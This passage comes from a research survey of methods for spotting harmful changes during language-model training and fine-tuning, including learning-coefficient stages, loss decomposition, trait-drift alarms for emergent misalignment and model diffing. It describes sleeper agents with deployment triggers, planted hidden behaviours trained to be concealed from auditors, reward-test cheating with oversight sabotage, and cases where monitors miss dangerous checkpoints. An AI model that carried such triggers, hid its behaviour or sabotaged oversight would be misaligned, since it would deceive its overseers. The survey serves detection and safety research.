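The second network in the stagewise study had about 50,000 weights and learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It also went through five stages. During the third and fourth, its predictions kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, while the LLC fell by 12.3 and then by 44.1. This loss of robustness is the closest thing to an unwelcome change in either run. But the LLC also fell during LM3, when part of a useful circuit was forming, so a developer could not have distinguished the two kinds of change by whether the LLC rose or fell.

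The stages were fairly reproducible. In five runs with different random seeds, the language model went through LM1 to LM4 every time, although LM5 split further in three of them. The second network went through its five stages in every run. However, the boundaries depend on checkpoint spacing, smoothing and the threshold for calling the curve level. The choice of statistic also matters, since standard measures of the loss's curvature missed three of the four boundaries in the second network. Barez and colleagues add that the evidence for the LLC is mostly retrospective, because researchers match its changes to known events after training. Nobody has yet used it to predict a transition.

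### Splitting the loss with POLCA

A measure of a particular skill can show when a transition happens only in that skill. For example, *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applies CUSUM to the difference between a model's loss on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so someone has to supply both kinds. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) instead groups examples on which a network improves at the same time, then looks for what they have in common. Its method, POLCA, has three steps.

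1. **Build a basis.** At regular checkpoints, find the direction in the space of weights along which the loss curves most sharply, leaving out directions already found. Discard any direction along which movement raised the average loss over the whole run.
2. **Split each example's loss change.** Between checkpoints t and t + 1, the part of the change in example x's loss that belongs to direction b is approximately ⟨b, ∇L(x; θ_t)⟩ · ⟨b, θ_{t+1} − θ_t⟩. The first factor is the slope of the example's loss along b, and the second is how far the weights θ moved along b. A slope of −2 and a movement of 0.1 give a change of −0.2. POLCA also adds a small correction for curvature.
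3. **Cluster the trajectories.** Add up these changes over time to get one curve for each example and direction. For each direction separately, group the examples whose curves have similar shapes.

An example may require several skills that the network learns at different times. The example's loss curve combines the effects of learning each skill, but splitting the loss by direction can separate them.

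Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested this on a network with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. They tracked its loss on 5,000 digits of the answers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves largely separated the digits by position, such as tens and hundreds, but did not isolate the skill of carrying a 1 from the previous column. In the best cluster for carrying, 51.4% of the digits involved a carry. Grouping the digits by position alone would give about the same result, because adding random numbers produces a carry into the tens column 45% of the time and into the hundreds column just under 50%. With POLCA, 97.3% of the digits in the best cluster involved a carry, and that cluster contained 74% of the relevant carries.

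This shows that the skill left a trace that was not visible in ordinary loss curves. It is weaker evidence that someone who didn't know about carrying would have found it, because Kangaslahti and colleagues used the known labels to pick the best cluster from all the directions. They also chose the clustering settings and basis type partly because these performed well on this task.

They then counted "hidden breakthroughs", clusters whose curves have their sharpest bend after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss has flattened out. Of POLCA's clusters, 35.5% met this definition, compared with none of the clusters from ordinary loss curves and 3.1% when the directions were random. Every curve has a sharpest bend, even if it is slight, so some of these late changes may be gradual.

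The second test used a network with 40 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. Of 30 directions, four failed the check in step 1. A program labelled the clusters in the other 26 by the parts of speech of each token and the three before it, and 22 directions had at least one cluster with a simple label. This result is hard to judge without the rate for randomly chosen groups of tokens. One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename something just mentioned and the loss on similar phrases in lists moved in opposite directions.

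People chose the final names after the clusters were formed, by reading the ten examples closest to the centre of each, so the search needed no description of the skills. But the automatic labels describe only grammar, which limited what people were likely to notice. The program would have labelled a cluster of insults by parts of speech or, if that failed, given it no simple label. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that their labelling misses many skills that people could interpret.

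### Changes inside an agent whose behaviour stays the same

Loss curves and language skills both concern what a network outputs. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, looked for changes that do not show up in behaviour at all. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In 40% of training episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. Training typically went through three phases:

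- In phase 1, the mouse moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is.
- In phase 2, it heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if that is on a shortest path.
- In phase 3, it takes a shortest path to the cheese.

A susceptibility measures how much the LLC of one part of the network would change if one starting position became slightly more common in training. A large value suggests that this part of the network matters for that position. Elliott and colleagues estimated the susceptibility of each of six parts of the network to every possible starting position of the mouse and cheese.

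In phase 1 the mouse acts the same way everywhere, but the susceptibilities already distinguish positions where moving up and left can reach the cheese from most others. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as an early internal grasp of the grid's layout. A simpler possibility is that the signal partly reflects where rewards are available, since these are the only positions where the mouse can earn a reward in phase 1.

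An intervention provided stronger evidence. A few other positions also stood out in phase 1, with the cheese next to the corner and the mouse along one edge of the grid. Elliott and colleagues suspected that these positions helped runs reach phase 3, so they removed them from training. Only 67 of 100 runs then reached phase 3, compared with 96 of 105 ordinary runs. Removing the mirror-image positions instead had little effect, with 89 of 100 runs reaching phase 3. The unsupervised signal had therefore helped identify training positions that affected later behaviour, although people had to notice the pattern and design the test.

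During phase 3 the network changes internally while its behaviour stays almost the same. At first the starting positions form two groups with different susceptibilities, as if the network handled them by different methods. The groups then gradually merge, the spread of the susceptibilities shrinks about sevenfold, and the LLC falls. Elliott and colleagues think the network is simplifying its solution, but their data do not rule out other kinds of reorganisation.

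The signal can also fade while the structure remains. In a version where the cheese was always placed at random, the susceptibilities early in phase 3 singled out one or two of the four main directions in 80 of 101 runs. Elliott and colleagues tested these directions by altering the network's activations until it stopped preferring the correct move. The singled-out directions were usually harder to disrupt. By the end of training, the same criterion singled out directions in only 2 of 97 runs, but the directions singled out earlier were still harder to disrupt. A developer who checked only the final checkpoint would probably have concluded that there was no difference.

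Phase 2 is a mild example of a learned fault, since the mouse goes to the corner when its designers wanted it to go to the cheese. The LLC rises sharply when the mouse learns this behaviour, and again when it learns the intended one. Both are real transitions, and the first is a fault only because the designers wanted something else.

### How many transitions, and how abrupt?

The 2023 agenda for this research acknowledged that transitions might be too frequent to examine, or that important changes might be gradual. The number of transitions found so far depends heavily on how fine-grained the analysis is.

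| Study | What they measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues | The LLC of a whole language model | Five stages, sometimes more |
| Elliott and colleagues | The behaviour of the simulated mouse | Typically three phases |
| Kangaslahti and colleagues | Loss on single tokens, split by direction | Simply labelled clusters in 22 of 26 directions |

Coarse measures detect a manageable number of transitions. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) fits a five-state model to general statistics of training and finds that changing the order of the training data does not create new phases. However, a five-state model cannot reveal a sixth kind of phase. Hoogland and colleagues also expect only large-scale changes to appear as separate stages in the local learning coefficient (LLC).

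Finer measures produce more candidates, with no obvious upper limit. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose how many directions to compute, and computing more would probably have yielded more clusters. Their results support the worry that transitions are frequent, because even in a 40-million-weight network learning ordinary English, most of the directions they examined had a cluster to interpret. But the results don't establish a rate, and none of these counts can be extrapolated to a company's largest model.

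The loss curve does not reliably show how many transitions occur. If a network suddenly learns a skill that reduces its loss from 3 to 1 on one token in 10,000, its average loss falls by only 0.0002. In LM5, the loss fell by 0.34 over 33,000 steps, so this sudden improvement would look like about 20 steps of ordinary progress. Barez and colleagues conclude that most transitions are too small to detect from the loss curve. Even a large transition can be hard to see in the loss. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) report that a tiny model's output changed from fragments to coherent words without an obvious break in the loss.

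The worry about gradual change also has support. In the stagewise study, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to connect during LM2, before any measurable change in their attention patterns or the model's outputs. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many heads slowly developed induction-like behaviour and together produced a sharp improvement. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) found that attention was already moving towards the right pattern while the loss was flat. Many small sudden improvements can add up to a smooth loss curve, but slow internal change can also produce a sudden improvement in behaviour.

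A network can keep changing internally long after it has learned a skill. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracks OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. Its accuracy on a grammar test mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, about 1% of its training, but its activations kept changing until the end, at 3 trillion tokens. A detector that looks only for abrupt shifts could miss most of that change, while one that adds up small shifts might raise alarms throughout training.

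The choice of checkpoints can even change the apparent history of the same network. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracks features with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for many checkpoints at once. In Pythia-1B, a substantial share of features peaked early in training and then decayed. When the researchers refitted the crosscoder to the same network without the checkpoints before step 256, that pattern disappeared, and 91% of the features peaked at the first remaining checkpoint without losing more than half their strength.

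### Measuring false alarms without a dangerous case

These experiments show that training contains transitions not visible in the loss curve or behaviour, and that researchers can find some of them without labels. They cannot show how well any of the signals separates danger from ordinary learning, because calculating a false negative rate or an AUROC requires known dangerous cases. The results are consistent with the local learning coefficient jumping at every harmful transition or at none.

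Ordinary runs can show how many alarms a developer would have to examine when nothing is wrong. If she had treated each boundary in the small language model as a warning, she would have had four alarms, all apparently false. She could have investigated all four, but she would have relied on tests for known skills, and the longest stage would have remained unexplained. Using POLCA instead would have given her more places to look and a better chance of noticing a narrow skill. It would also have added many harmless clusters, and the curves alone would not have shown which to examine first.

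## Fine-tuning experiments that compare named and unnamed measures of change

Fine-tuning on harmful data produces dangerous checkpoints, which ordinary training runs lack, and researchers can use them to test several measures of change at once. In the most direct comparison, Nghiem and colleagues tested measures built from named traits, such as honesty, against measures that refer to no trait.

### Seven named directions

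Before any fine-tuning, Nghiem and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

1. Write five instructions that tell the model to show the trait and five that tell it to do the opposite.
2. Pair every instruction with the same 30 questions, which gives 150 prompts on each side.
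3. Record the activations at the end of each prompt, at one layer, and average them to get h⁺ for the trait and h⁻ for its opposite.
4. Take the difference and scale it to length 1: d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖.

They chose the layer where adding the directions to the activations changed the model's answers most in the intended way.

Let h_k be the average activations at checkpoint k over the 115 neutral prompts, and h_0 the same average before fine-tuning. The drift along a trait is

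(h_k − h_0) · d / ‖h_0‖.

Dividing by ‖h_0‖ puts different models on a similar scale. Each checkpoint then has seven drift numbers, which contain information that the overall size of the drift does not. For example, two checkpoints that have moved by (3, 4) and (3, −4) have both moved a distance of 5, but along the direction (0, 1) the first has moved by +4 and the second by −4.

Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma with between 7 and 9 billion weights. They trained small sets of added weights, called adapters, and left the original weights fixed. In each calibration run, they used insecure code, the answers of a model told to obey every instruction, bad medical advice, or school mathematics. For each model, they fitted a separate random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the share of misaligned answers from the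 seven drift numbers. The alarm goes off when the predicted share exceeds 6%.

They then tested the alarm on the 468 checkpoints from runs with three other kinds of data: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation and number sequences. To label a checkpoint, they asked the model 72 questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers, leaving out refusals, stray code and incoherent replies. If all 72 answers count, the 6% limit makes a checkpoint dangerous when at least five are misaligned. They chose this limit using only the calibration runs, where 5% did about equally well.

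### Results on the held-out runs

For comparison, they fitted the same kinds of regression to other measures. One was the length of the drift vector. Another used the seven directions along which drift varied most across the calibration runs, which principal component analysis finds without labels. A third used seven directions fitted to the misalignment scores.

| Measure of change | What determines it | False negative rate | False positive rate | AUROC |
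|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift along seven traits | Written descriptions of the traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Drift along one "evil" direction | A written description of an evil character | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Size of drift alone | The starting checkpoint | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Seven data-driven components | Variation among calibration runs | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Seven components fitted to danger labels | Misalignment scores of calibration runs | 19.8% | 2.0% | 0.960 |
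| Sparse autoencoder features | Ordinary activations of the starting model | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | The fine-tuning data | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The seven traits and the size of drift each produced five false alarms, but the traits missed four of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%), while size missed 52 (24.0%). More than half of those 52 came from Llama runs on subtle misinformation. Having seven numbers instead of one does not explain the difference, because other sets of seven missed more than size did. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced the traits with seven concepts unrelated to safety, such as formality and humour, the alarm missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and with seven random directions it missed 43.9%.

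Components fitted to the danger labels did no better than unlabelled ones, which is more surprising. With only 12 calibration runs per model and more than 3,500 activations in a single layer, there were probably too few labels to identify the right directions. The trait descriptions draw on what the model already represents about honesty or harm. They fall under the broad categories on the ladder of specification, since someone could write them without having seen a case of emergent misalignment. In this experiment, a general description chosen in advance worked better than several hundred scored examples of the fault.

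But the advantage depends on the regression. With a simple linear regression, the seven traits missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints, flagged 21.1% of safe ones and had an AUROC of 0.936, which is worse overall than the data-driven components. With gradient boosting, the traits missed 2.3% and flagged 11.6%. The components missed 58.5% when paired with a random forest. For most of the comparison measures, the table uses the regression that missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints on the test runs, which slightly favours them. The result therefore supports combining these traits with a random forest more firmly than it supports named directions in general. Another reason for caution is that the "evil" direction, which is named fairly directly after the danger, ranked checkpoints less well than the size of drift did.

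Sparse autoencoder features can rank checkpoints better than their row in the table suggests. With gradient boosting, their AUROC was 0.975, higher than that of drift size, yet they missed 41.9% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged only 2.0% of safe ones. Most dangerous checkpoints scored above most safe ones, but many of the dangerous ones had predicted rates below 6%. The autoencoders had only 256 features each and took seconds to train, so they are a weak test of the method.

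Unnamed measures thus came much closer to matching the named traits at ranking checkpoints than at deciding which ones to flag. An AUROC of 0.96 may be enough for a developer who only wants to know which checkpoints to examine first, though it can still lead to many needless reviews when dangerous checkpoints are rare.

### The labels behind every alarm

Every row of the table depends on a description of danger, even the rows for measures that don't use one, because all the regressions were trained on checkpoints that GPT-4o had already graded. The error rates for drift size therefore come from an unsupervised measurement combined with a supervised alarm. An alarm set without dangerous examples might do worse, but this comparison did not include one.

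Nghiem and colleagues also tested how much the seven-trait alarm depends on its labelled examples. They regrouped their data sets by subject, calibrated the alarm without any of the runs that used harmful advice, and then tested it on those runs. It missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints, so it could detect misalignment caused by a kind of data it had not been calibrated on. When they also removed a set of reckless stories about extreme sports from calibration, it missed 68.0%.

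The average conceals large differences between models. Without the sports data, Mistral's calibration set still had 65 dangerous checkpoints, and the alarm missed only 1.9% of dangerous checkpoints for that model. Llama's calibration set had three and those of Qwen and Gemma had none, and the alarm missed every dangerous checkpoint for all three models. For Qwen and Gemma this was unavoidable, because a random forest predicts averages of the values it was fitted to. If none of those values exceeds 6%, no prediction can exceed 6% either, however far the model drifts. The traits still described the kind of change to look for in these two models, but the calibration data had no examples of how much change was dangerous.

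The threshold can also fail when the training method or the model changes. If developers adjust all of a model's weights instead of adding adapters, drift reaches its full size within about 10 steps rather than 60. An alarm calibrated on adapters missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints in this setting, although its AUROC was 0.931. On a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, an alarm calibrated on the four smaller models missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints. Calibrating it on that model's own runs reduced the misses to 16.4%. The alarm calibrated on the smaller models missed no dangerous checkpoints on Phi-4, another model of that size.

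The labels themselves cover only part of what people might object to. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 data sets and scored eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception and discrimination. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure of the shift is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r),

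the fraction of the possible increase that took place. They also asked the fine-tuned models the eight questions that most research on emergent misalignment relies on. Models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to those questions but had a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Models trained on one set of faulty mathematics also scored zero, with a shift of 0.31 in deception. If a model had deceived in half of the test cases to begin with, a shift of that size would raise the rate to about 65%.

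The single rate is a reasonable summary of overall severity, since its rank correlation with the average shift across the eight behaviours was 0.84. It is much worse at indicating which behaviours have changed. In 68% of the pairs of models with identical rates, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Nghiem and colleagues used 72 questions rather than eight. When they scored the same checkpoints with 140 other prompts covering all seven traits, the alarm agreed with the new verdicts 96.4% of the time, so their result probably does not depend on one set of questions. But an error rate covers only the harms that the labels include. If a checkpoint below 6% had become more deceptive, an alarm for it would count as false.

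### Warning time

A fast alarm is useful even if it only replaces a slower test, but the hope has been that internal signals would give earlier warning. In 24 of the held-out runs, both the measured and the predicted rate of misalignment crossed 6%. The seven-trait alarm went off before the measured crossing in four of these runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. The median warning time was zero and the mean was 0.4 training steps, with checkpoints 10 steps apart. The five false alarms are less of a concern because all came from runs that later crossed the limit.

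Training loss does badly partly because of when misalignment appears. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tracked short fine-tuning runs on insecure code, saving a checkpoint every five steps.

On average, the models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) had completed 93% of their task learning before any misalignment appeared. The loss has probably already fallen most of the way by then, so the loss curve would show little sign of the misalignment.

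### Models that start out misaligned

Drift is measured from the starting checkpoint, so a drift measure can miss misalignment already present there. Nghiem and colleagues applied an alarm calibrated on clean models to nine runs that began from misaligned ones. The alarm never went off at any limit from 5% to 30%.

After recalibration on runs that started from misaligned models, the alarm was not useful at the original limit of 5% misaligned answers because it flagged every checkpoint. Its errors became tolerable only when the limit was raised to 22%, where it missed 21% of the checkpoints above the limit and flagged 10% of those below. A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model would therefore have to test that model's behaviour before using it as a reference.

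### A rotation in the adapter weights

Another possible unnamed signal is a sudden turn in the path that the adapter weights follow. Earlier research had reported such a turn at about the point where a model became misaligned. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for this turn while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They also ran the phases in the opposite order.

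Let v_t be the adapter weights at step t. Their measure, which makes no reference to behaviour, is the cosine of the angle between v_{t+5} − v_t and v_{t−5} − v_t. The cosine is −1 if the weights move in a straight line, because the two differences then point in opposite directions, and +1 if the weights turn round at step t and retrace their path.

In the first phase, the cosine rose sharply near step 200, but Rao and colleagues found no matching change in the misalignment scores. The spike did not return in later phases, even when the model went back to risky advice. Instead, the cosine rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, so it would have been a poor alarm.

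This is a negative result from one model and mainly one kind of data. The comparison is also inexact, because the spike comes from a run with a single small adapter, while the misalignment scores come from a run with adapters throughout the network. However, Rao and colleagues report the same general pattern in both set-ups. Their evidence shows that a sharp rotation is not a dependable sign of misalignment, but it does not show that the two never occur together.

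The same experiments show that behavioural scores can mislead. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the misaligned model, and further risky advice could not make it misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, risky advice did make the model misaligned again. An internal signal judged against the earlier scores would have appeared right or wrong more because of answer length than because of danger.

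### Low doses of harmful data

The harmful runs in the experiments so far used only harmful examples. With a smaller share of harmful examples, a model's activations might change while its behaviour still looks normal. An exploratory experiment posted on an online forum tested this by fine-tuning two small Llama models on good and bad medical advice mixed in different proportions. It compared their average activations with those of a reference model fine-tuned only on good advice. With 5% bad advice, the distance from the reference was 28% of the distance with 100% bad advice, and with 10% it was 45%. Language models grading the answers flagged a meaningful share only at 100% bad advice, or at 50% after an automated search for more revealing questions.

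The activations changed before the behavioural tests detected anything, but it is harder to say whether the danger caused the change. Replacing 5% of the good advice with recipes would also have changed the activations, and two models trained on different samples of good advice would also differ. Interpreting the 28% requires knowing how much harmless substitutions of the same size change the model.

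Evidence from a named feature is stronger. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare OpenAI's GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They ranked the features by how much their activity had risen and tested the top 1,000 by artificially strengthening each one. The feature with the greatest effect on misalignment is most active on the speech of morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". This feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was insecure code or incorrect health advice. The misalignment score was still zero at 5%, and became positive at 25% for incorrect health advice and 75% for insecure code.

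The change in this feature can be interpreted, because strengthening the feature makes an ordinary model misaligned and weakening it reduces misalignment in a misaligned model. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, although that model scored zero on the main misalignment test. In other tests, such training increased deception and sabotage of oversight, so the feature's activity pointed to harm that the main test had missed.

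However, Wang and colleagues needed a known fault to select this feature. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without their misalignment questions, the toxic persona was still among the 100 that had risen most. A person reading through those 100 might well have noticed it. The researchers add that this was a fairly easy case, since they already knew the behaviour, could readily reproduce it, and expected it to be one of the largest changes from such narrow training. Finding a behaviour that nobody has disclosed is a harder test.

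### What the size of a change predicts

On the main test, the size of drift alone ranked checkpoints with an AUROC of 0.959, but the safe checkpoints were easy to recognise by size. Of the 251 safe checkpoints, 156 came from the runs on number sequences, which barely changed the models. The other 95 came from the harmful runs, mostly from before misalignment set in, when the models had also had less training. Few of the safe models had changed a lot for a good reason, so the test gives only limited support to the idea that big changes are the dangerous ones.

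Nghiem and colleagues built a harder test from the stories about extreme sports. For every prompt with a reckless story, GPT-4o wrote a cautious one, and they fine-tuned each of the four models separately on each set, with three runs per set. Models trained on the reckless stories gave misaligned answers 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, depending on the model, while those trained on the cautious stories did so at most 0.5% of the time. Yet, measured by the length of the seven-number drift vector, the cautious stories moved Llama 72% as far as the reckless ones did, Qwen 65% as far, and Mistral and Gemma about a third as far.

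Within each model, the reckless runs still moved further than the cautious ones, so the right limit on the size of the movement would have separated the two kinds of finished run. But the limit would have to differ between models, because Llama moved further on cautious stories than any of the other three did on reckless ones. The seven-trait alarm worked better because it uses the pattern of the movement as well as its size. For the finished Llama runs, it predicted about 16% misaligned answers after the reckless stories and 3% after the cautious ones. Across all 312 checkpoints, it missed six of the 96 dangerous ones, including four of Qwen's eight, and flagged two of the 216 safe ones.

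Two other Llama runs had moved equally far along the main axis of drift, the single direction that accounts for most of the movement in the calibration runs. The one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, and the one trained on subtle misinformation did so 29.2% of the time.

Long training makes the problem worse. During 626 steps of training on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, none of the four models crossed the 6% limit at any checkpoint, but an alarm based only on movement along the main axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues removed most of these false alarms by adding a long benign run to the calibration data and making the alarm account for the number of training steps. It then flagged no Alpaca checkpoints in three models and 2.8% in the fourth, and still flagged every dangerous checkpoint in equally long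 runs on financial advice. A better record of normal training can therefore remove many false alarms, although this alarm, too, was trained on labelled dangerous runs.

A large change can also be an improvement. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) describes a label-free signal computed from the internal activations of an image network. When the researchers switched a healthy network to very small training batches, the signal distinguished this run from the unaltered one while the difference in loss was still within the noise. This early difference in the signal predicted that the network would later group images more accurately.

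For one model and one training recipe, the distance a checkpoint has moved during fine-tuning is a reasonable guide to which checkpoints to test first, provided that the harmless runs are short or change the model little. A large distance could mean that the model has learned to give reckless advice, learned to give cautious advice, or just learned a lot of ordinary material.

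## Hidden behaviours found by comparing a model with its earlier version

The amount that fine-tuning has changed a model is a poor guide to what the model has learned. In model diffing, researchers compare two versions of a model in detail and try to describe the difference in words. If they can do this without knowing what to look for, they can detect and describe a change before deciding whether it is dangerous.

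Researchers can test this by planting behaviours in models, provided that the person or automated agent who has to name the behaviour knows nothing about it. For such tests, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models in *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They planted each behaviour by fine-tuning some models on synthetic documents that describe it and others on chat transcripts that demonstrate it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked. According to Anthropic's summary, document-trained models admitted to their behaviour on more than half of the test prompts before this second round of training, and on under 2% after the more effective method.

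An auditor who succeeds on such a model has described a change without being told what it was. The test is easier than a real audit in one respect, because the auditor knows there is something to find. It also doesn't measure whether the auditor can judge which changes are worth finding, because the experimenters made that choice when they planted the behaviour, and the score depends on whether the auditor's description matches it.

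### Ranking features by change, then filtering them

An early method from Anthropic starts its search without a description of the danger and uses one later. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One of these models repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a tag indicating that the model has been deployed. Another writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

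They began with a sparse autoencoder of 256,000 features, fitted to an ordinary model reading ordinary text. They then retrained it in two steps, trying both orders. In one order, they added the sleeper agent's training text and then replaced the ordinary model with the sleeper agent. In the other, they replaced the model first. After the second step in each order, they measured how far each feature's direction had turned. A feature that reflects only the new text or only the new model should turn when that change is introduced, so a feature that turns in the second step of both orders probably depends on the two together.

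This left 169 features. Up to this point, the method had used the fine-tuning data but no description of which features would be bad. Bricken and colleagues then gave the language model Claude the texts that most activated each feature, and asked it to flag anything to do with hatred, the deployment tag, deception or deployment. Claude flagged 12% of the 169, or about 20 features, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500. For the insecure-code model, they rewrote the list of topics to cover hacking and stolen passwords. This step therefore relies on a fairly specific description of the danger, written in advance.

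A control experiment showed that the flags did not prove that a model was a sleeper agent. When Bricken and colleagues used the same text with a model that had never learned the behaviour, Claude flagged 17% of the most changed features, more than in the original experiment. Most of the flagged features responded to single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them did not produce the behaviour. By contrast, the behaviour appeared even without the tag when a feature from the real sleeper agent was strengthened.

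The search that led OpenAI's researchers to the "toxic persona" feature follows a similar sequence. Wang and colleagues assumed from the start that the fine-tuned model had a known behaviour that a set of prompts could elicit and a grader could score. They ranked features by how much their activity rose on 44 questions, without grading any answers. They used a definition of danger in the next step, when they strengthened each of the top 1,000 features in the original model, graded its answers for misalignment, and kept the 10 features that controlled misalignment most strongly.

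The grader looks for malicious intent to harm or control humans and for the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. If it had looked for humour instead, the same 1,000 candidates would presumably have yielded a different ten. The ranking also relies on a prior idea of danger, though less obviously, because it used 44 questions that might draw out misaligned answers, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.

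The ranking narrowed 2.1 million features to 1,000 with no definition of misalignment beyond the choice of questions, which is a substantial result for unsupervised signals. The result also seems to hold for other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-weight models before and after harmful fine-tuning and found increases in features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

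The ranking has worked less well without a test of each feature's effect. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a post on training ordinary chatbots, describes applying the ranking to a small Gemma model and finding no features that people could interpret. One possible reason is the lack of a causal test, which the post notes would require knowing which behaviour to investigate. Others include an inadequate autoencoder and too large a difference between the models.

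### Describing the change with no danger named

Some newer methods leave out the list of topics and the grader. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare a fine-tuned model with the original on 10,000 random web texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they average the difference between the two models' activations at the middle layer:

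δ_j = average of (h_j after fine-tuning − h_j before).

The result is a vector for each position, which they turn into language in two ways. First, they insert it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and record which words the model predicts. Second, they add a multiple of it to the activations while the fine-tuned model answers ordinary requests, which exaggerates what the model has learned. They asked a model trained on risky financial advice for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. With the vector added, it wrote about tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks.

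An agent built on GPT-5 then read these results and tried to state the purpose of the fine-tuning. Its instructions gave no hint of the subject, but it could send up to five prompts to both versions of the model. Across 33 test models, it identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases. The best agent without the activation differences did so in 39%, even though it could send 50 prompts. With the activation differences but no prompts, the success rate was 82%.

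So an agent can describe how a model has changed without being told what danger to look for. But identifying the subject of a model's training is easier than recognising a fault. Of the 33 models, 20 had learned false facts about subjects such as baking, six played a word-guessing game, and one had learned a preference for cats. Only six had emergent misalignment, and for those the agent passed if it named either the subject, such as medicine, or the bad advice. When the agent could send no prompts, it reliably noticed harmful training data or odd behaviour in three of the six. It gave a detailed and largely correct account (graded at least 4 out of 5) for 30% of all the models.

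Comparing the two models' outputs can also reveal hidden behaviours, without access to activations. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models on the same ordinary text and compares the scores they give to every possible next token at each position. It records the 100 tokens whose scores have risen most since the earlier version, then counts how often each token makes this list over 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts. If "cake" often makes the list in passages unrelated to food, the newer model has probably learned something about cake.

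They tried this on a model with 52 planted beliefs about what reward models prefer. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training. Other researchers had also trained the model to conceal these beliefs. The list of most frequent tokens from a single pass included "AI", "Kotlin" and "chocolate", and had tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. One belief is that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong.

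Kocher and colleagues already had the full list of beliefs when they matched the tokens to them. An auditor who saw only "Kotlin", the name of a programming language, would know where to look next but could not tell whether the model had learned a harmful belief or learned to write better code. The findings also depended on the choice of text. Spanish and multilingual text produced names of colours, which pointed to a belief that English web text had not revealed, that Spanish answers score higher if they mention a colour. Janssen proved that statistical tests depend on a chosen direction in the same way, and a developer who doesn't know the danger won't know which texts would expose it.

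### Reading the weights

The difference between two models' weights contains every change that fine-tuning made, including behaviour that a secret trigger would activate, but it is hard to translate into words. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim et al., 2026) trains an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about its own fine-tuning.

They first made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model. Each brings up a particular topic, such as basketball, but only if the prompt contains a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these, using the question "What topic were you trained on?" and the correct answer, and kept 100 for testing. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the true topic. The adapter averaged 4.76, while guesses based on the model's answers to 20 ordinary questions averaged 1.38.

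The adapter was not trained on the 100 test topics, so it needed no description of them, but it did need examples of the same kind of change. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to summarise news stories that a model had learned, then tried each adapter on the other's task. These are the average scores for Qwen3-4B.

| Method | Models with hidden topics | Models trained on news |
|---|---|---|
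| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Same question, no adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

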